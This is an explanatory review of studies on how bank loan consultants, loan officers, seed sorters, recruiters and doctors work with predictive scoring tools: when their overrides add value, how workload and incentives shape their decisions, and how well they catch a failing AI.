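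People at AI Provider, the bank's supplier, still shape CleverLoan's decisions. The software finds patterns in customers' repayments, and AI Provider's management checks the resulting criteria. After many refugees arrived in 2015, the data indicated that people who had recently moved to Germany defaulted more often. AI Provider's board approved a new criterion, and CleverLoan began rejecting anyone who had lived in the country for less than six months. AI Provider does not share the underlying algorithms with Main Finance's consultants or even its managers. Main Finance has the formal authority to lend its own money, but a few people at AI Provider hold much of the real authority over who gets a small loan.

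### Protecting a professional identity

How the consultants felt about this depended on their experience. Those who had made loan decisions before CleverLoan saw it as a threat, and one described themselves as a "data entry assistant". Others had come from reception or the service counter, or were new to the bank, and could not have worked as consultants without the software. They had the same job description as their experienced colleagues and mostly liked the work.

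Strich and colleagues identified four ways in which experienced consultants protected their professional identity. First, they approached customers earlier. CleverLoan alerts a consultant when a customer applies for a loan elsewhere, using data from SCHUFA, the German credit bureau. One consultant used such an alert to invite a customer in and offer a single loan that would replace several. Second, consultants sold more products, such as savings plans, which drew the conversation away from the loan decision. Third, they stressed their superiority over the newcomers, who they thought would be helpless if the system went offline. Fourth, some falsified the data.

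CleverLoan does not verify how long a customer has lived in Germany. Some consultants worked out that length of residence affected the decision, and when the screen showed red for a rejection, they changed the entry from one year to two and the screen turned green. One consultant explained that the customer had seemed nice, and that the change was perhaps also a half-conscious attempt to get some power back.

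AI Provider noticed the manipulation and added software that searches for suspicious changes to the entries. Its former chief executive said the company tolerates some manipulation and usually does nothing about a single consultant, but responds when it finds a cluster in one branch. If a consultant manipulates data deliberately, Main Finance bears the loss.

These changes work as overrides, although the bank's official override rate for such loans is zero. AI Provider can see when a consultant changes an entry after a rejection, but some of those changes only correct typing mistakes. Strich and colleagues do not report how the loans obtained with false entries turned out, so it is unclear whether the consultants who cheated chose good borrowers. False entries may also distort what the software learns. If a recent arrival gets a loan this way and repays it, the records show a repayment by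 someone who had lived in Germany for longer, so evidence that could have counted against the six-month rule appears to support it.

The newcomers had no lost power to recover, and they used the software to look more competent. They used its charts and prepared explanations as a guide in customer meetings, and when a customer objected to a rejection, they pointed to the system. They could also put questions to AI Provider by live chat without revealing to colleagues what they didn't know. One said that you can't make mistakes because the system makes the decision. At least in front of the customer, these consultants could let the system take the blame for them, which reverses Elish's moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system.

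### Explaining a decision made elsewhere

Mayer and colleagues studied what happens when the consultant tells the customer. They focus on expert authority, which depends on whether clients accept the expert's decisions. A consultant can have that standing with a customer without any real authority over the loan.

Consultants used to earn this acceptance by fitting the decision to the customer and explaining their reasons. One would tell a customer that a loan he could not afford would only lead him deeper into debt. With CleverLoan, consultants can no longer adjust the decision and often cannot make sense of it. The software lists reasons for each rejection on a page of bullet points. One consultant was baffled when it gave "unstable financial situation" as the reason for rejecting someone with an above-average income and no debts. But if consultants admit that they neither made the decision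 nor understand it, customers may wonder why they came to a branch.

The consultants hid the software, a practice that Mayer and colleagues call masking. They turned the screen away from customers and explained decisions in their own terms. If the screen listed low income as the reason for a rejection and the consultant thought the income was high, she might instead mention a new threshold caused by inflation, or a bad credit history. In one meeting, a consultant blamed a rejection on the customer's credit history. When the customer replied that he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted that there must be an entry he didn't know about.

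Made-up reasons can harm the customer. Someone rejected because of debt could pay it down and apply again, but they have nothing useful to act on if they are told about a threshold that does not exist.

Few customers complained, so the consultants carried on. Customers assumed that the consultant knew best, applied for a loan only once or a few times over several years, and could try another bank if they were unconvinced. During the last field visit, in 2025, a manager worried that customers would see no point in a bank with branches if the technology seemed to do everything.

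Masking is hard to reconcile with the newcomers' accounts from 2019. One newcomer liked to show customers the rejection because it ended the discussion. Mayer and colleagues do not separate the consultants by experience. Hiding the software makes most sense for people whose standing rested on their own judgement, so the finding may describe the experienced consultants better than the newcomers.

### Two conditions, and two other workplaces

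The same study compares the bank with a plant-breeding company and the recruitment department of a consumer goods firm. In all three, management gave a decision to a predictive model that the experts could not easily overrule, and the experts still had to present the result to a client. Mayer and colleagues conclude that two conditions shaped how the experts fared: whether clients think the expert knows something they don't, and whether the two meet often enough for the expert to learn what the client needs. Bank customers respected the consultants' knowledge but rarely came back, so the bank met only the first condition.

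At the plant-breeding company, seed sorters had judged batches by eye and hand. Machines that combined X-ray and other images with a learned model took over the sorting, and the sorters now switched the machines on and off, loaded the seeds and cleaned the work floor. Supply chain managers, who decide where to send the seed, still asked the sorters why a batch had failed. At first the sorters hid the model's role, as the bank's consultants did, and said something about the seeds' colour. The managers complained that this didn't help them choose a country for the batch. The sorters then studied the images and learned which patterns meant that seeds would come up late or unevenly. They began meeting the managers every week, ran small studies comparing images with results in the field, and taught the managers to read the images too. Managers came to rely on the sorters when a buyer complained.

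Recruiters at the consumer goods firm started from a weaker position, because senior managers thought their own business experience made them better judges of candidates. When a model began scoring applicants' personalities in 2018, the recruiters could no longer see the CVs, but they now had scores that looked objective, and they showed them off. Managers liked the scores until they tried to use them, and one asked whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad. From the end of 2019, the recruiters spent four months with the developers on a new report that compared each candidate with current employees and suggested interview questions. Managers then used the report to question candidates and settle doubts about them.

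| | Clients respect the expert's special knowledge | Regular contact with clients | First response | Later response | Standing with clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan consultants | Yes | No | Hide the model | No change | Weaker |
| Seed sorters | Yes | Yes | Hide the model | Add their own knowledge to its output | Stronger |
| Recruiters | No | Yes | Show off the model | Redesign its output for the client | Stronger, at least at first |

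The recruiters gained standing although their clients doubted their expertise. This evidence suggests that regular contact restores an expert's standing, while respect for the expert's knowledge affects how the expert goes about restoring it. Three cases cannot establish this firmly, and none lacked both conditions. The seed sorters and recruiters also dealt with colleagues who had to keep working with them, whereas bank customers could leave. An expert whose dissatisfied clients leave quietly will learn little from them, however good the explanation is.

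Acceptance also does not show that the decision was right. The recruiters made the scores easier to use but no more accurate. One senior manager, torn over a candidate, cited her high AI score as a reason to hire her. Mayer and colleagues suspect that the recruiters' standing may not last, because the new report hides how much they contributed to it.

### Green, yellow and red

Main Finance gives its branch staff less discretion than many German lenders seem to. *Human in the Loop im Feld Kreditvergabe* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), examines consumer loans of up to about a million euros. It draws on 13 interviews with 19 experts, ten of whom worked for lenders.

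In the process they describe, a bank's system combines the bank's own data on the applicant with a credit bureau score and shows a traffic light. Green means staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. Front-desk staff have, in effect, no discretion in green or red cases. Yellow means the system cannot reach a clear result, and the case goes to a risk analyst, to whom the front-desk worker may make a non-binding recommendation. A red case goes to a higher level only if the front-desk worker spots an exception or the customer insists.

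The analysts have far more freedom. They can see the rating and everything else the bank knows, they can overrule the rating, and according to the experts they typically make one or two decisions a day. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, the bank gives authority to the people who have time to find information the tool lacks. However, the tool's rating also determines which cases they see, so they can correct it on uncertain cases but never see the ones it wrongly rates green or red.

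*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper from the same project, describes a man who accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment would easily cover the gap, but the rating system counted him as having no income. Some front-desk staff can overrule such a result, and in some cases they process the application by hand, as one bank did with a mortgage for parents on parental leave. Human judgement can also hurt the applicant. One credit department turned down a business customer because another firm in the same industry had once defaulted.

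All three stories come from one adviser at HypoVereinsbank, a large German bank, and Züger and colleagues caution that practice elsewhere may differ. Still, her situation contrasts with that at Main Finance. Because she can send an odd case for manual processing, she doesn't need to invent a date of arrival and makes the exception openly.

The experts told Züger and colleagues that these systems follow fixed rules set by the bank's management. They do not learn from data, although some staff who use them every day call them AI. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) likewise describes adaptive systems as not yet widely used for checking creditworthiness. CleverLoan is therefore unusual in German lending. Whether a fixed rule or a learned one turned the light red makes little difference to the worker at the desk, since she can change neither. It matters more to her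 managers, who wrote the fixed rules and could explain them if they chose to. The managers at Main Finance do not know how CleverLoan reaches its decisions.

### Which skills went, and whose

Braverman's account of deskilling partly fits Main Finance. Consultants used to judge whether a customer would repay, set the terms and decide how to run the meeting. CleverLoan now does all of this, and the planning has moved to AI Provider. A newcomer can start using CleverLoan after a short training course.

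The experienced consultants have a new task, which is to spot customers who may soon need money and sell them other products. But CleverLoan supplies the alerts and suggests the products, so this draws on less of their own knowledge than lending did. Guessing the model's criteria is also a skill, but not one the bank is likely to want. The seed sorters did much better. They lost their authority to decide just as completely, yet they learned to connect images with the way seeds grow, a connection that neither they nor the model's reports could explain before. Losing the decision therefore did not by itself determine what happened to workers' skills. Unlike the consultants, the sorters had clients who kept asking questions and a machine whose images they could study.

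Deskilling also affected each group of consultants differently. The experienced consultants' training lost its value. The former service staff moved up into a job the bank would not previously have given them, because CleverLoan lowered the skill the job requires. Strich and colleagues do not report what happened to anyone's pay. They note that German labour law often stops employers from dismissing staff or cutting their pay when technology takes over their tasks, so similar software could harm workers more elsewhere.

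The study interviewed the consultants once, about two years after the change, and recorded what they believed they had lost. It did not test their skills or the experienced consultants' claim that they could manage without the system, and it did not include anyone who resented the change enough to leave. The larger loss may come later, because the newcomers are not learning to judge a loan at all. Strich and colleagues warn that errors in the system might go unnoticed if its users lack the knowledge to question it. The lenders in the HIIG study, by contrast, let junior analysts work slowly so that they build up experience.

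### A banker's effect on the customer

A bank that no longer needs its consultants' judgement may still want them because customers accept advice more readily from a person. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans.

The researchers first built a machine-learning model that produced investment advice, and showed the advice to bankers, who had the final say. The bankers changed the kind of advice customers would receive, but its average quality did not fall. The researchers then invited customers in the branch to invest money that the study provided. Each customer made an initial choice, received advice and made a final choice. The researchers randomly gave some customers the model's advice, labelled as coming from an AI, and others the advice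 the bankers had settled on, labelled as coming either from a human and an AI working together or from a human alone.

Customers followed the collaborative advice more closely than the AI's, especially on riskier investments, and earned more as a result. A separate online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement increased people's emotional trust in the advice, though they did not seem to think she had made it better. The savings-bank comparison alone could not have shown this, because the bankers there had also changed the advice.

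Labelling the bankers' advice as purely human made no significant difference, so the savings bank's customers did not seem to mind that a banker had used AI. If the same were true at Main Finance, the consultants there would be hiding the software, and sometimes inventing reasons, to avoid a loss of trust that openness might not cause. But the savings bank's customers could ignore the advice and their bankers could change it, while a consultant at Main Finance has to announce a refusal that she had no part in.

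Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a banker's involvement makes customers more willing to take AI-based advice "for better or worse". The advice in their experiment was worth taking, but a banker would presumably make bad advice more persuasive too. Persuading customers to accept a decision is useful only if somebody has checked the decision. The experiment did not include a banker who delivers the advice but cannot change it, which is the consultants' position at Main Finance. Customers would find it hard to tell whether the banker they are dealing with has that power.

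## A Chinese lender that brought loan officers back

A lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang let a model decide on its small loans, as Main Finance did, but unlike Main Finance it later hired people to make the decisions again. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the lender's loan records to study when officers improve on the model's advice and when they do worse than it.

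The company opened in December 2015 and lends to small business owners. Until 2020, its loan officers judged applicants on their finances and on softer evidence such as their reputation in business. From 2021, a model decided every application without human involvement. In mid-2023, the company switched to having the model recommend a decision and a loan officer make it.

Two changes in the market prompted the return. Regulators capped the company's interest rates at 24% a year. A model can accept a risky borrower by charging more, but once the rate reaches the cap, it can only reject the borrower. Competition had also increased, so the company wanted to lend to a wider range of small businesses, for which it expected soft information to matter more. Chen and colleagues do not compare profits across the three periods, so the return is not evidence that the model had lent badly on its own.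 The officers were experienced new hires from other financial institutions.

### Half an hour with the applicant

People apply through the company's app, its website or a branch. A customer officer, whose department's job is to bring in applications, helps with the form and collects the business's accounts. The model combines this information with more than 20,000 variables from sources such as the central bank's credit registry, data vendors and records of the applicant's spending. Its report recommends approval or rejection and, in either case, includes an amount, an interest rate and a loan length.

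The company then assigns the file at random to a loan officer, who meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes. She approves or rejects the application, sets the terms, and writes down her reasons and anything new she learned. An approved customer receives a line of credit and draws on it four times on average.

These officers have formal authority over every part of the loan, and the interview gives them a fair chance of learning something the model lacks. Overruling the model takes little extra effort, since they have to write down their reasons either way. The random assignment also helps the researchers, because officers cannot choose easy files or applicants they know, and it is chance whether an officer and an applicant come from the same province.

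### Larger, cheaper and longer loans

The company approved 28,198 loans in 2024. Chen and colleagues dropped loans that had not yet matured and some with missing data, leaving 18,490 loans approved by 24 officers. The officers were much more generous than the model.

| | Model's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average credit line | CNY 126,947 | CNY 161,846 (about $22,000) |
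| Average interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Average length | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Average profit per loan | CNY 12,109 (estimated) | CNY 13,153 |

For 60.9% of these loans, the model had recommended rejection. This is not the override rate, which can't be calculated because the data contain only approved loans. If officers upheld 600 rejections for every 61 loans they approved against the model's advice, the override rate would be 9%. If they upheld only 30, it would be 67%. Either way, the officers had real authority over whom the company lent to, since most of its lending in 2024 went to people the model had recommended rejecting.

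On average, the officers' decisions earned an estimated CNY 1,044 more per loan than the model's terms would have. But their changes lowered the value of about 43% of the loans, and the largest losses were bigger than the largest gains. After Chen and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of values at each end, the effect of an officer's changes ranged from a loss of 23.6% of the money lent to a gain of 11.4%.

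The company never lent on the model's terms in 2024, so the researchers had to estimate what it would have earned on them. They assumed that a customer would have drawn the same share of a smaller credit line and repaid in the same pattern, including any default. In their worked example, the model recommended a line of CNY 100,000 at 15.8% and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The customer drew 100,000, half of his line, and the company made 5,933. Under the model's terms, he would have drawn 50,000, and the company would have made 3,491. The researchers therefore credit the officer with the difference of 2,442, or 2.44% of the money lent.

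The calculation has a simple structure. Write *r* for the model's credit line as a fraction of the officer's, π for the company's profit on each yuan it lent, and δ for the extra it would have made on each yuan at the model's interest rate. The officer's contribution per yuan lent is then

$$(1-r)\,\pi - r\,\delta$$

In the example, *r* is 0.5, π is 5.93% and δ is 1.05%, which gives 2.44% again. An officer gains by lending more than the model's amount to somebody who repays, and loses by charging a lower interest rate than the model's. In practice, loan size accounted for about 37% of the variation in the officers' contribution, and the interest rate for about 4%.

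### What helped and what hurt

Chen and colleagues next looked for loan features associated with a larger or smaller contribution. They found soft information in the officers' written reasons. Research assistants sorted 2,000 comments by topic, and the researchers trained a language model on them to sort the rest. One officer wrote that a borrower's son supported the family business and might help to repay the loan. Another explained that a borrower's debts had risen because of renovations to the family home, which were now finished.

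Some officers also had reasons to favour a borrower or to approve too quickly. They were supposed to visit the customer officers occasionally to check that nobody was making applications look better than they were, but trips to remote provinces took a long time. The company also showed each officer's approvals in real time on a large screen in the meeting room. Chen and colleagues counted an officer as under pressure if she had approved fewer loans that day than usual by that hour.

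The researchers used two signs of algorithm aversion. The first was that the borrower already had loans elsewhere, which makes a case more complicated and should favour the model. The second was that the officer asked for documents the model had already processed. To measure fatigue, they looked at the busiest hours of the day and the working days next to public holidays.

On 1 July 2024, halfway through the period the data cover, the company changed how it evaluated its officers. Until then it had no formal evaluation policy. Officers received a salary and a bonus, and their main target was the number of loans they approved. The new policy gave equal weight to the number of approvals and the default rate on loans approved in the previous 12 months.

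For each feature, the table shows the difference in the officers' contribution between loans with and without it, in percentage points of the money lent. A dagger marks a difference that is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long comment from the officer | 25.3% | +0.37 | +0.26† | +0.48 |
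| Comment on business prospects | 14.1% | +0.22 | +0.02† | +0.47 |
| Comment on family support | 12.7% | +0.46 | +0.20† | +0.79 |
| Lawsuit or odd cash flow explained | 15.0% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | 34.3% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15† |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31† |
| Customer officer in a remote province | 12.6% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20† |
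| Officer behind on approvals | 41.1% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | 38.3% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asked for documents already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Approved in a peak hour | 25.6% | −0.23 | 0.00† | −0.60 |
| Approved next to a holiday | 5.0% | −0.39 | −0.22† | −0.85 |

Once officers were held accountable for defaults, they seem to have made better use of what they learned about a borrower's family and prospects. The harm from an officer and borrower sharing a home province shrank until it was no longer detectable, as did the harm from a distant customer officer. An officer who answers for defaults has less reason to do a favour for someone from home. These results fit the car-loan experiment, where underwriters who earned money for each contract priced risky loans too low.

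However, the new policy left the screen up, and approvals still counted for half of the evaluation. Officers who were behind on approvals did worse than before. The two signs of algorithm aversion also became more harmful, and Chen and colleagues infer that officers rely less on the model when their own pay depends on the quality of their decisions. Fatigue had no detectable effect in the first half of the year but a clear effect in the second, perhaps because officers were putting more effort into each file.

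The comparison has no control group, and other things changed at about the same time. Until mid-2024, one executive ran both the department that brings in applications and the one that approves them. The company then separated the two, which could also explain why officers became less lenient. The data also include fewer loans from the second half of the year than from the first (7,115 against 11,375), probably in part because recent loans were less likely to have matured. The results show how the pattern changed, but not whether the officers' average contribution rose.

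The researchers may also have measured something other than algorithm aversion. Neither sign shows that the model's advice was better than the officer's own judgement. An officer who asks to see a bank statement again may distrust either the model or the customer officer who submitted the statement. Borrowers with several loans are harder to judge, and the car underwriters, who had no algorithm, did worst on complex loans.

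Officers' caution could also explain the result for borrowers with other debts. That result hardly changes when the researchers leave out every loan that defaulted, but among repaid loans, lending more nearly always earns more. An officer who was more careful than usual with a borrower already in debt would therefore appear to have destroyed value.

The twelve features together explain only about 3% of the variation in the officers' contribution, so most of the difference in quality between overrides comes from other factors or chance.

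### How far to trust the estimate

The study's main weakness is that the model's profit is hypothetical. In the worked example, the model's limit of CNY 100,000 would have let the customer borrow the full 100,000 he actually drew. If he had borrowed that much at 15.8%, the same arithmetic gives a profit of about 6,980, and the officer's generosity would have cost the company about 1,050. Chen and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that people borrow a fixed amount whatever their limit, and they are probably right for many customers. When they made that assumption anyway, most of the results became weaker.

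The problem is worse for the 61% of loans that the model advised against, which the company would not have made if it had followed the model. The researchers assume instead that it would have lent the model's recommended amount at the previous month's average interest rate, as a stand-in for lending the money to somebody else. But they keep the actual borrower's repayments, so if an officer approves someone the model rejected and he defaults, the default counts against the model as well. The study therefore cannot show whether the officers were right to approve these borrowers, which was the most consequential use of their authority. Chen and colleagues do report that these loans earned less than the ones that the model and the officers both approved.

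Whether the model or the officers earned more depends on the interest rate assumed for these loans. An earlier draft of the study used the model's recommended rate throughout, which averaged about 18%. The model's average profit was then CNY 13,377, slightly more than the officers' CNY 13,153, and the officers' changes lost an average of 0.5% of the money lent. The present version uses the lower market rate for rejected applicants, and the officers earn more. The lower rate is easier to defend, since the company could hardly expect to lend the money elsewhere at the rate it would charge someone it had turned down. But because the result reverses with this one assumption, it is weak evidence that people add value.

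Miao Liu, an accounting researcher at Boston College, raised two further objections. His 2022 study had found that a machine-learning model outperformed loan officers at a Chinese small-business lender. In a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu (2026) called the assumption of equal defaults the most troubling one. An officer's worst mistake is to lend so much that a borrower defaults when he would have repaid the model's smaller loan. The calculation assumes he would have defaulted on that loan too, so it leaves out much of the damage. Liu added that the assumption leaves the model's recommendations with no information about default, though predicting default is a credit model's purpose. The assumption could also favor the model, because the officers charged less and allowed more time, and some borrowers might have defaulted on the model's terms.

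His other objection is that the data leave out rejected applicants. Chen and colleagues say that officers rarely reject an applicant whom the model approves, but Liu wanted to see the counts. If officers approve doubtful applicants only after hearing something good about them, the approved loans will make soft information look more useful than it is. He thought the harm from personal ties and targets might instead be underestimated, because the stricter officers' rejections are missing. He suggested comparing applicants just above and just below the model's cut-off, and estimating how the chance of late payment varies with a loan's size, rate and length.

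In all of Chen and colleagues' alternative calculations, officers did worse when they were behind on approvals, when the customer officer was in a remote province and when the borrower had other loans. The only result on soft information that held in every calculation was that officers did better when they had found an explanation for a lawsuit or a strange cash flow. This is plausible, because when the model's data show that a borrower's debts have jumped, the officer can use the half-hour interview to ask why.

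### Knowing when to disagree

The officers' changes made nearly as many loans worse as better, so a lender would like its staff to override more selectively. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) tested one way to achieve this with a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. They varied whether the evaluators had a little or a lot of information about the applicant, and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale.

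Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, although the size of the gain differed across the four combinations. In an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explained that the algorithm was already very accurate and that evaluators helped by correcting a fairly small number of its mistakes. When they disagreed with it too often, the decisions got worse.

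Showing evaluators the algorithm's rationale hardly changed how often they disagreed with it, but it did change which recommendations they disagreed with. They were more likely to object, and more likely to be right, when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. For example, if an algorithm recommends rejecting a shopkeeper but highlights his steady income and clean repayment record, the evaluator has a reason to think that this recommendation is less reliable than most. The improvement did not come from a general push towards scepticism, although the university's article describes the officers as encouraged to question the algorithm.

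Wang and colleagues found that differences in how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but added no value. According to Lu, the good overrides mostly approved qualified applicants whom the algorithm would have rejected, without a significant increase in bad loans. *1 + 1 > 2?*, by Lu and Zhang, also reports a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company in which evaluators did best when they had both plenty of information and the machine's explanations. This combination also reduced gender bias.

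A lender can also change what happens if the officer does nothing. Yanting Chen and colleagues, in the *Journal of Banking and Finance*, studied a lender that first gave its officers a credit score as advice and later let an algorithm decide unless an officer stepped in. The score alone had no visible effect on bias. Once the algorithm's decision became the default, the gap in loan terms between local and non-local borrowers narrowed substantially, and officers made only modest adjustments. This might suit a lender worried about officers who favour borrowers from their home area. But it works by getting officers to use less discretion, so a company that hired them to find good borrowers among the model's rejections would lose some of that benefit.

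### Forming a view first

Another common suggestion is to make people decide before they see the tool's answer, so that it cannot anchor them. Psychologists call such techniques cognitive forcing. BancaMia's committees reached more decisions when they had to decide before seeing a score, but that does not show that the method helps people catch a tool's errors. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), a randomized study in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested directly whether it does, using heart sounds.

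The 48 participants, whom the paper calls physicians, were 30 practising doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recordings and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that they were right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block they also paired each sound with the image from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before answering, while the other half answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

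Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, the participants did worse than the AI alone. In the other three, they beat the AI but did worse than people working without it, judging by the answers the second group gave before seeing the recommendation. Those initial answers did not get significantly less accurate as the AI deteriorated. That group was giving up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones.

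The researchers had predicted that deciding first would help. It didn't, and in the last block the participants who decided first did worse. Every AI recommendation in that block was wrong, so each correct answer was also an override. Participants who saw the recommendation first overrode it in 65% of cases, compared with 52% for those who decided first. With 24 people in each group, the size of that gap is uncertain, but nothing in the data suggests that deciding first protected anyone.

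Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that answered first, confidence in those first answers fell from block to block, although the answers were no worse. Trust in the AI also fell, but later.

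The setting was artificial. A real diagnostic tool would rarely go from 90% right to always wrong within 40 cases, and a real doctor would have the patient in the room. Everyone saw the blocks in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results. Schlicker and colleagues think time pressure and competing demands would make a doctor's task harder than it was in their quiet room.

The loan evaluators in one experiment had to find occasional mistakes by a good algorithm, and its stated reasons gave them a clue about each case. The doctors in the other had to notice that a good tool had started performing badly, and its recommendation was only one word, "normal" or "abnormal". From their own opinions, they could tell only that they disagreed with the AI. To override it, they also needed some reason to think it was wrong, and the 96% figure suggested that it was right.

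Schlicker and colleagues propose that, under human oversight, people with the tool should do better than the tool alone, or at least no worse than people without it. The Chinese lender cannot reliably apply either standard, because it has only an estimate of how the model performs alone and no record of how its present officers would decide without the model. It could measure the model's performance alone by leaving officers out of a random sample of applications and comparing repayments with those on the other applications.

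Schlicker and colleagues would also make hospitals and developers partly responsible for noticing when a tool fails. A doctor who sees ten recordings can easily miss a drop in accuracy from 90% to 60%, but a hospital that tracks thousands of results is much more likely to notice it. A lender could do the same by matching its officers' overrides to repayment records.

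## Who sets the pace: a bank's loan queue and a logistics firm

The loan officers in Zhejiang had half an hour with each applicant. Many people who work with a scoring tool have only a few minutes, and they can use their judgement only on files they have time to read.

### A day of 420 minutes

Take a loan officer who works 420 minutes a day and whose files each arrive with a recommendation. The figures here are invented. Accepting a recommendation takes her 2 minutes. Checking one, which means reading the file and forming her own view, takes 10. She has to finish every file on the day it arrives. If *N* files arrive, she needs 2*N* minutes just to sign them and 8 more for each one she checks, so the most she can check is

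$$\frac{420-2N}{8}$$

| Files in the day | Files she can check | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 42 | 100% |
| 60 | 37 | 62% |
| 120 | 22 | 18% |
| 210 | 0 | 0% |

For every four files beyond 42, she can check one fewer. With 210 she has no time to check any and might as well sign them in batches, though the bank's rules still let her override any of them. In terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, the queue caps *E*, however much effort she wants to make.

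An override that needs written reasons takes longer still. If writing them takes 15 minutes, the override takes 25 in total, long enough for her to have accepted twelve recommendations. If her supervisor counts finished files, every override puts her eleven files behind, and even a check that ends in agreement puts her four behind. The quota rewards her for agreeing with the tool, though nobody has told her to. It also gives her a reason not to look for errors when she is short of time, because finding one adds 15 minutes of work.

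If the tool is wrong about one file in ten, 120 files contain 12 errors, and an officer who checks 22 files at random will find about two of them. She will find more if she can guess which files deserve a closer look. If she guesses badly, the applicants whose files she leaves closed bear the consequences.

### Which files a busy officer reads

*Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies 92 loan officers at the headquarters of one of China's largest national banks. Between April 2013 and April 2014, they decided 145,982 applications from employees and small business owners, for loans averaging 66,461 yuan (about $10,800). Branch staff had already set the amount, length and interest rate, so an officer could only approve or reject. Chinese lenders had nothing like the American FICO credit score at the time, and the officers had no recommendation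 to follow. The study therefore covers only the pace of work and what people rely on when they have no tool.

Each file held a form of 10 to 20 pages, a credit report of about ten pages, and supporting documents that could run to hundreds. The median review time was 18 minutes. Officers said they felt rushed and used a few labels on the form to decide how long to spend on each applicant. Two labels concerned social status, showing whether the applicant worked in the public sector and whether he was a local resident or a migrant worker. Four concerned economic status, showing whether he had an employment certificate the bank recognised, an income certificate, regular pay and his own home.

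Huang and colleagues sorted applicants into a higher-status and a lower-status group, once by the social labels and once by the economic ones. Officers approved 52% of the higher group and 18% of the lower under the social labels, and 66% and 25% under the economic labels.

Comparing busy days with quiet ones could give the wrong answer. An officer who wants to relax may reject a pile of files without reading them, and the records would then show many decisions and few approvals, although nobody had given her more work. Huang and colleagues needed changes in workload that the officers had not caused. These came from the bank's central program, which assigned applications without any control by the officers and might send an officer five files on one day and 30 on another.

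The researchers used the number of files assigned to an officer that day and over the previous three working days to predict how many she would process. They then related her decisions to this predicted workload. This method, called instrumental variables, isolates the part of the workload that was outside the officer's control. Assignments explained more than 40% of the variation in how many files officers processed. The researchers compared each officer with herself within the same month, so differences between strict and lenient officers could not explain the result. They also checked that assignments were unrelated to the applicants' measured creditworthiness and to the officer's backlog. If assignments had depended on backlog, an officer could have received fewer files by working slowly.

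Applicants who apply during busy periods might still be worse in ways the files did not show. The researchers therefore made a second prediction for each application, using only the files the officer had received from other provinces. Receiving many applications from one province leaves her less time for an applicant from another, but it doesn't change anything about him.

The table compares the heaviest tenth of workloads with the lightest tenth. Its figures come from officers' actual workloads, and both predicted measures gave similar results. The ranges cover the two ways of sorting applicants.

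| | Lower-status applicants | Higher-status applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Down 52–53% | Down 37–38% |
| Approval rate, relative to its average | Down 39–45% | No significant change, sometimes slightly up |

Lower-status applicants were less likely to get a loan from an officer with a heavy workload. Given average approval rates of 18% and 25%, roughly eight to ten applicants in every hundred were denied a loan that an officer with a light workload would have approved.

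The fall in review time is partly a result of how it was measured. Huang and colleagues took the time between one decision and the officer's next, leaving out lunch and non-working hours, so an officer who makes more decisions in a day will have shorter gaps unless she works much longer. The larger fall for migrants than for locals is more informative, because the measure itself doesn't produce it. Officers also worked overtime more often when they were busy, on about 20% of their least busy days and over 60% of their busiest.

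Tiredness alone would not easily explain the pattern, although it may have hurt the Zhejiang lender's officers in peak hours. A tired officer might make worse decisions about every applicant, but here approvals fell for one group and held steady for the other.

### Why the fallback is a rejection

Huang and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which the officer sees an applicant's group for free and can pay a cost, in time and effort, to learn about him individually. If the interest rate is *r* and the chance of default is *p*, and a default loses the whole loan, each yuan lent brings an expected profit of

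$$(1-p)\,r - p$$

The loan officer approves applicants from a very safe group without reading their files, because reading would rarely change her mind. She rejects applicants from a risky group without reading theirs, because finding the few good borrowers is not worth the effort. She reads the files from groups in between.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with an *r* of 10%, individual default rates that vary around the group's average with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and a reading cost equal to 2% of the loan. With these values, she reads files from groups whose average default rate is between about 6% and 12%. If a heavier workload raises the cost of reading to 3%, the range shrinks to between about 8% and 10%. On a quiet day, she would read the files of applicants from groups that default 7% or 11% of the time. On a busy day, she would approve the first applicant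 and reject the second without reading either file.

At the bank itself, officers should rarely have approved loans without reading the files. Huang and colleagues estimate that the bank earned about 5.35% a year on repaid loans, after funding costs, and lost about 60% on defaulted ones. An unread file is therefore worth approving only if the chance of default is below about 8%. Since officers turned down two-thirds of applicants, few groups of applicants can have looked that safe to them.

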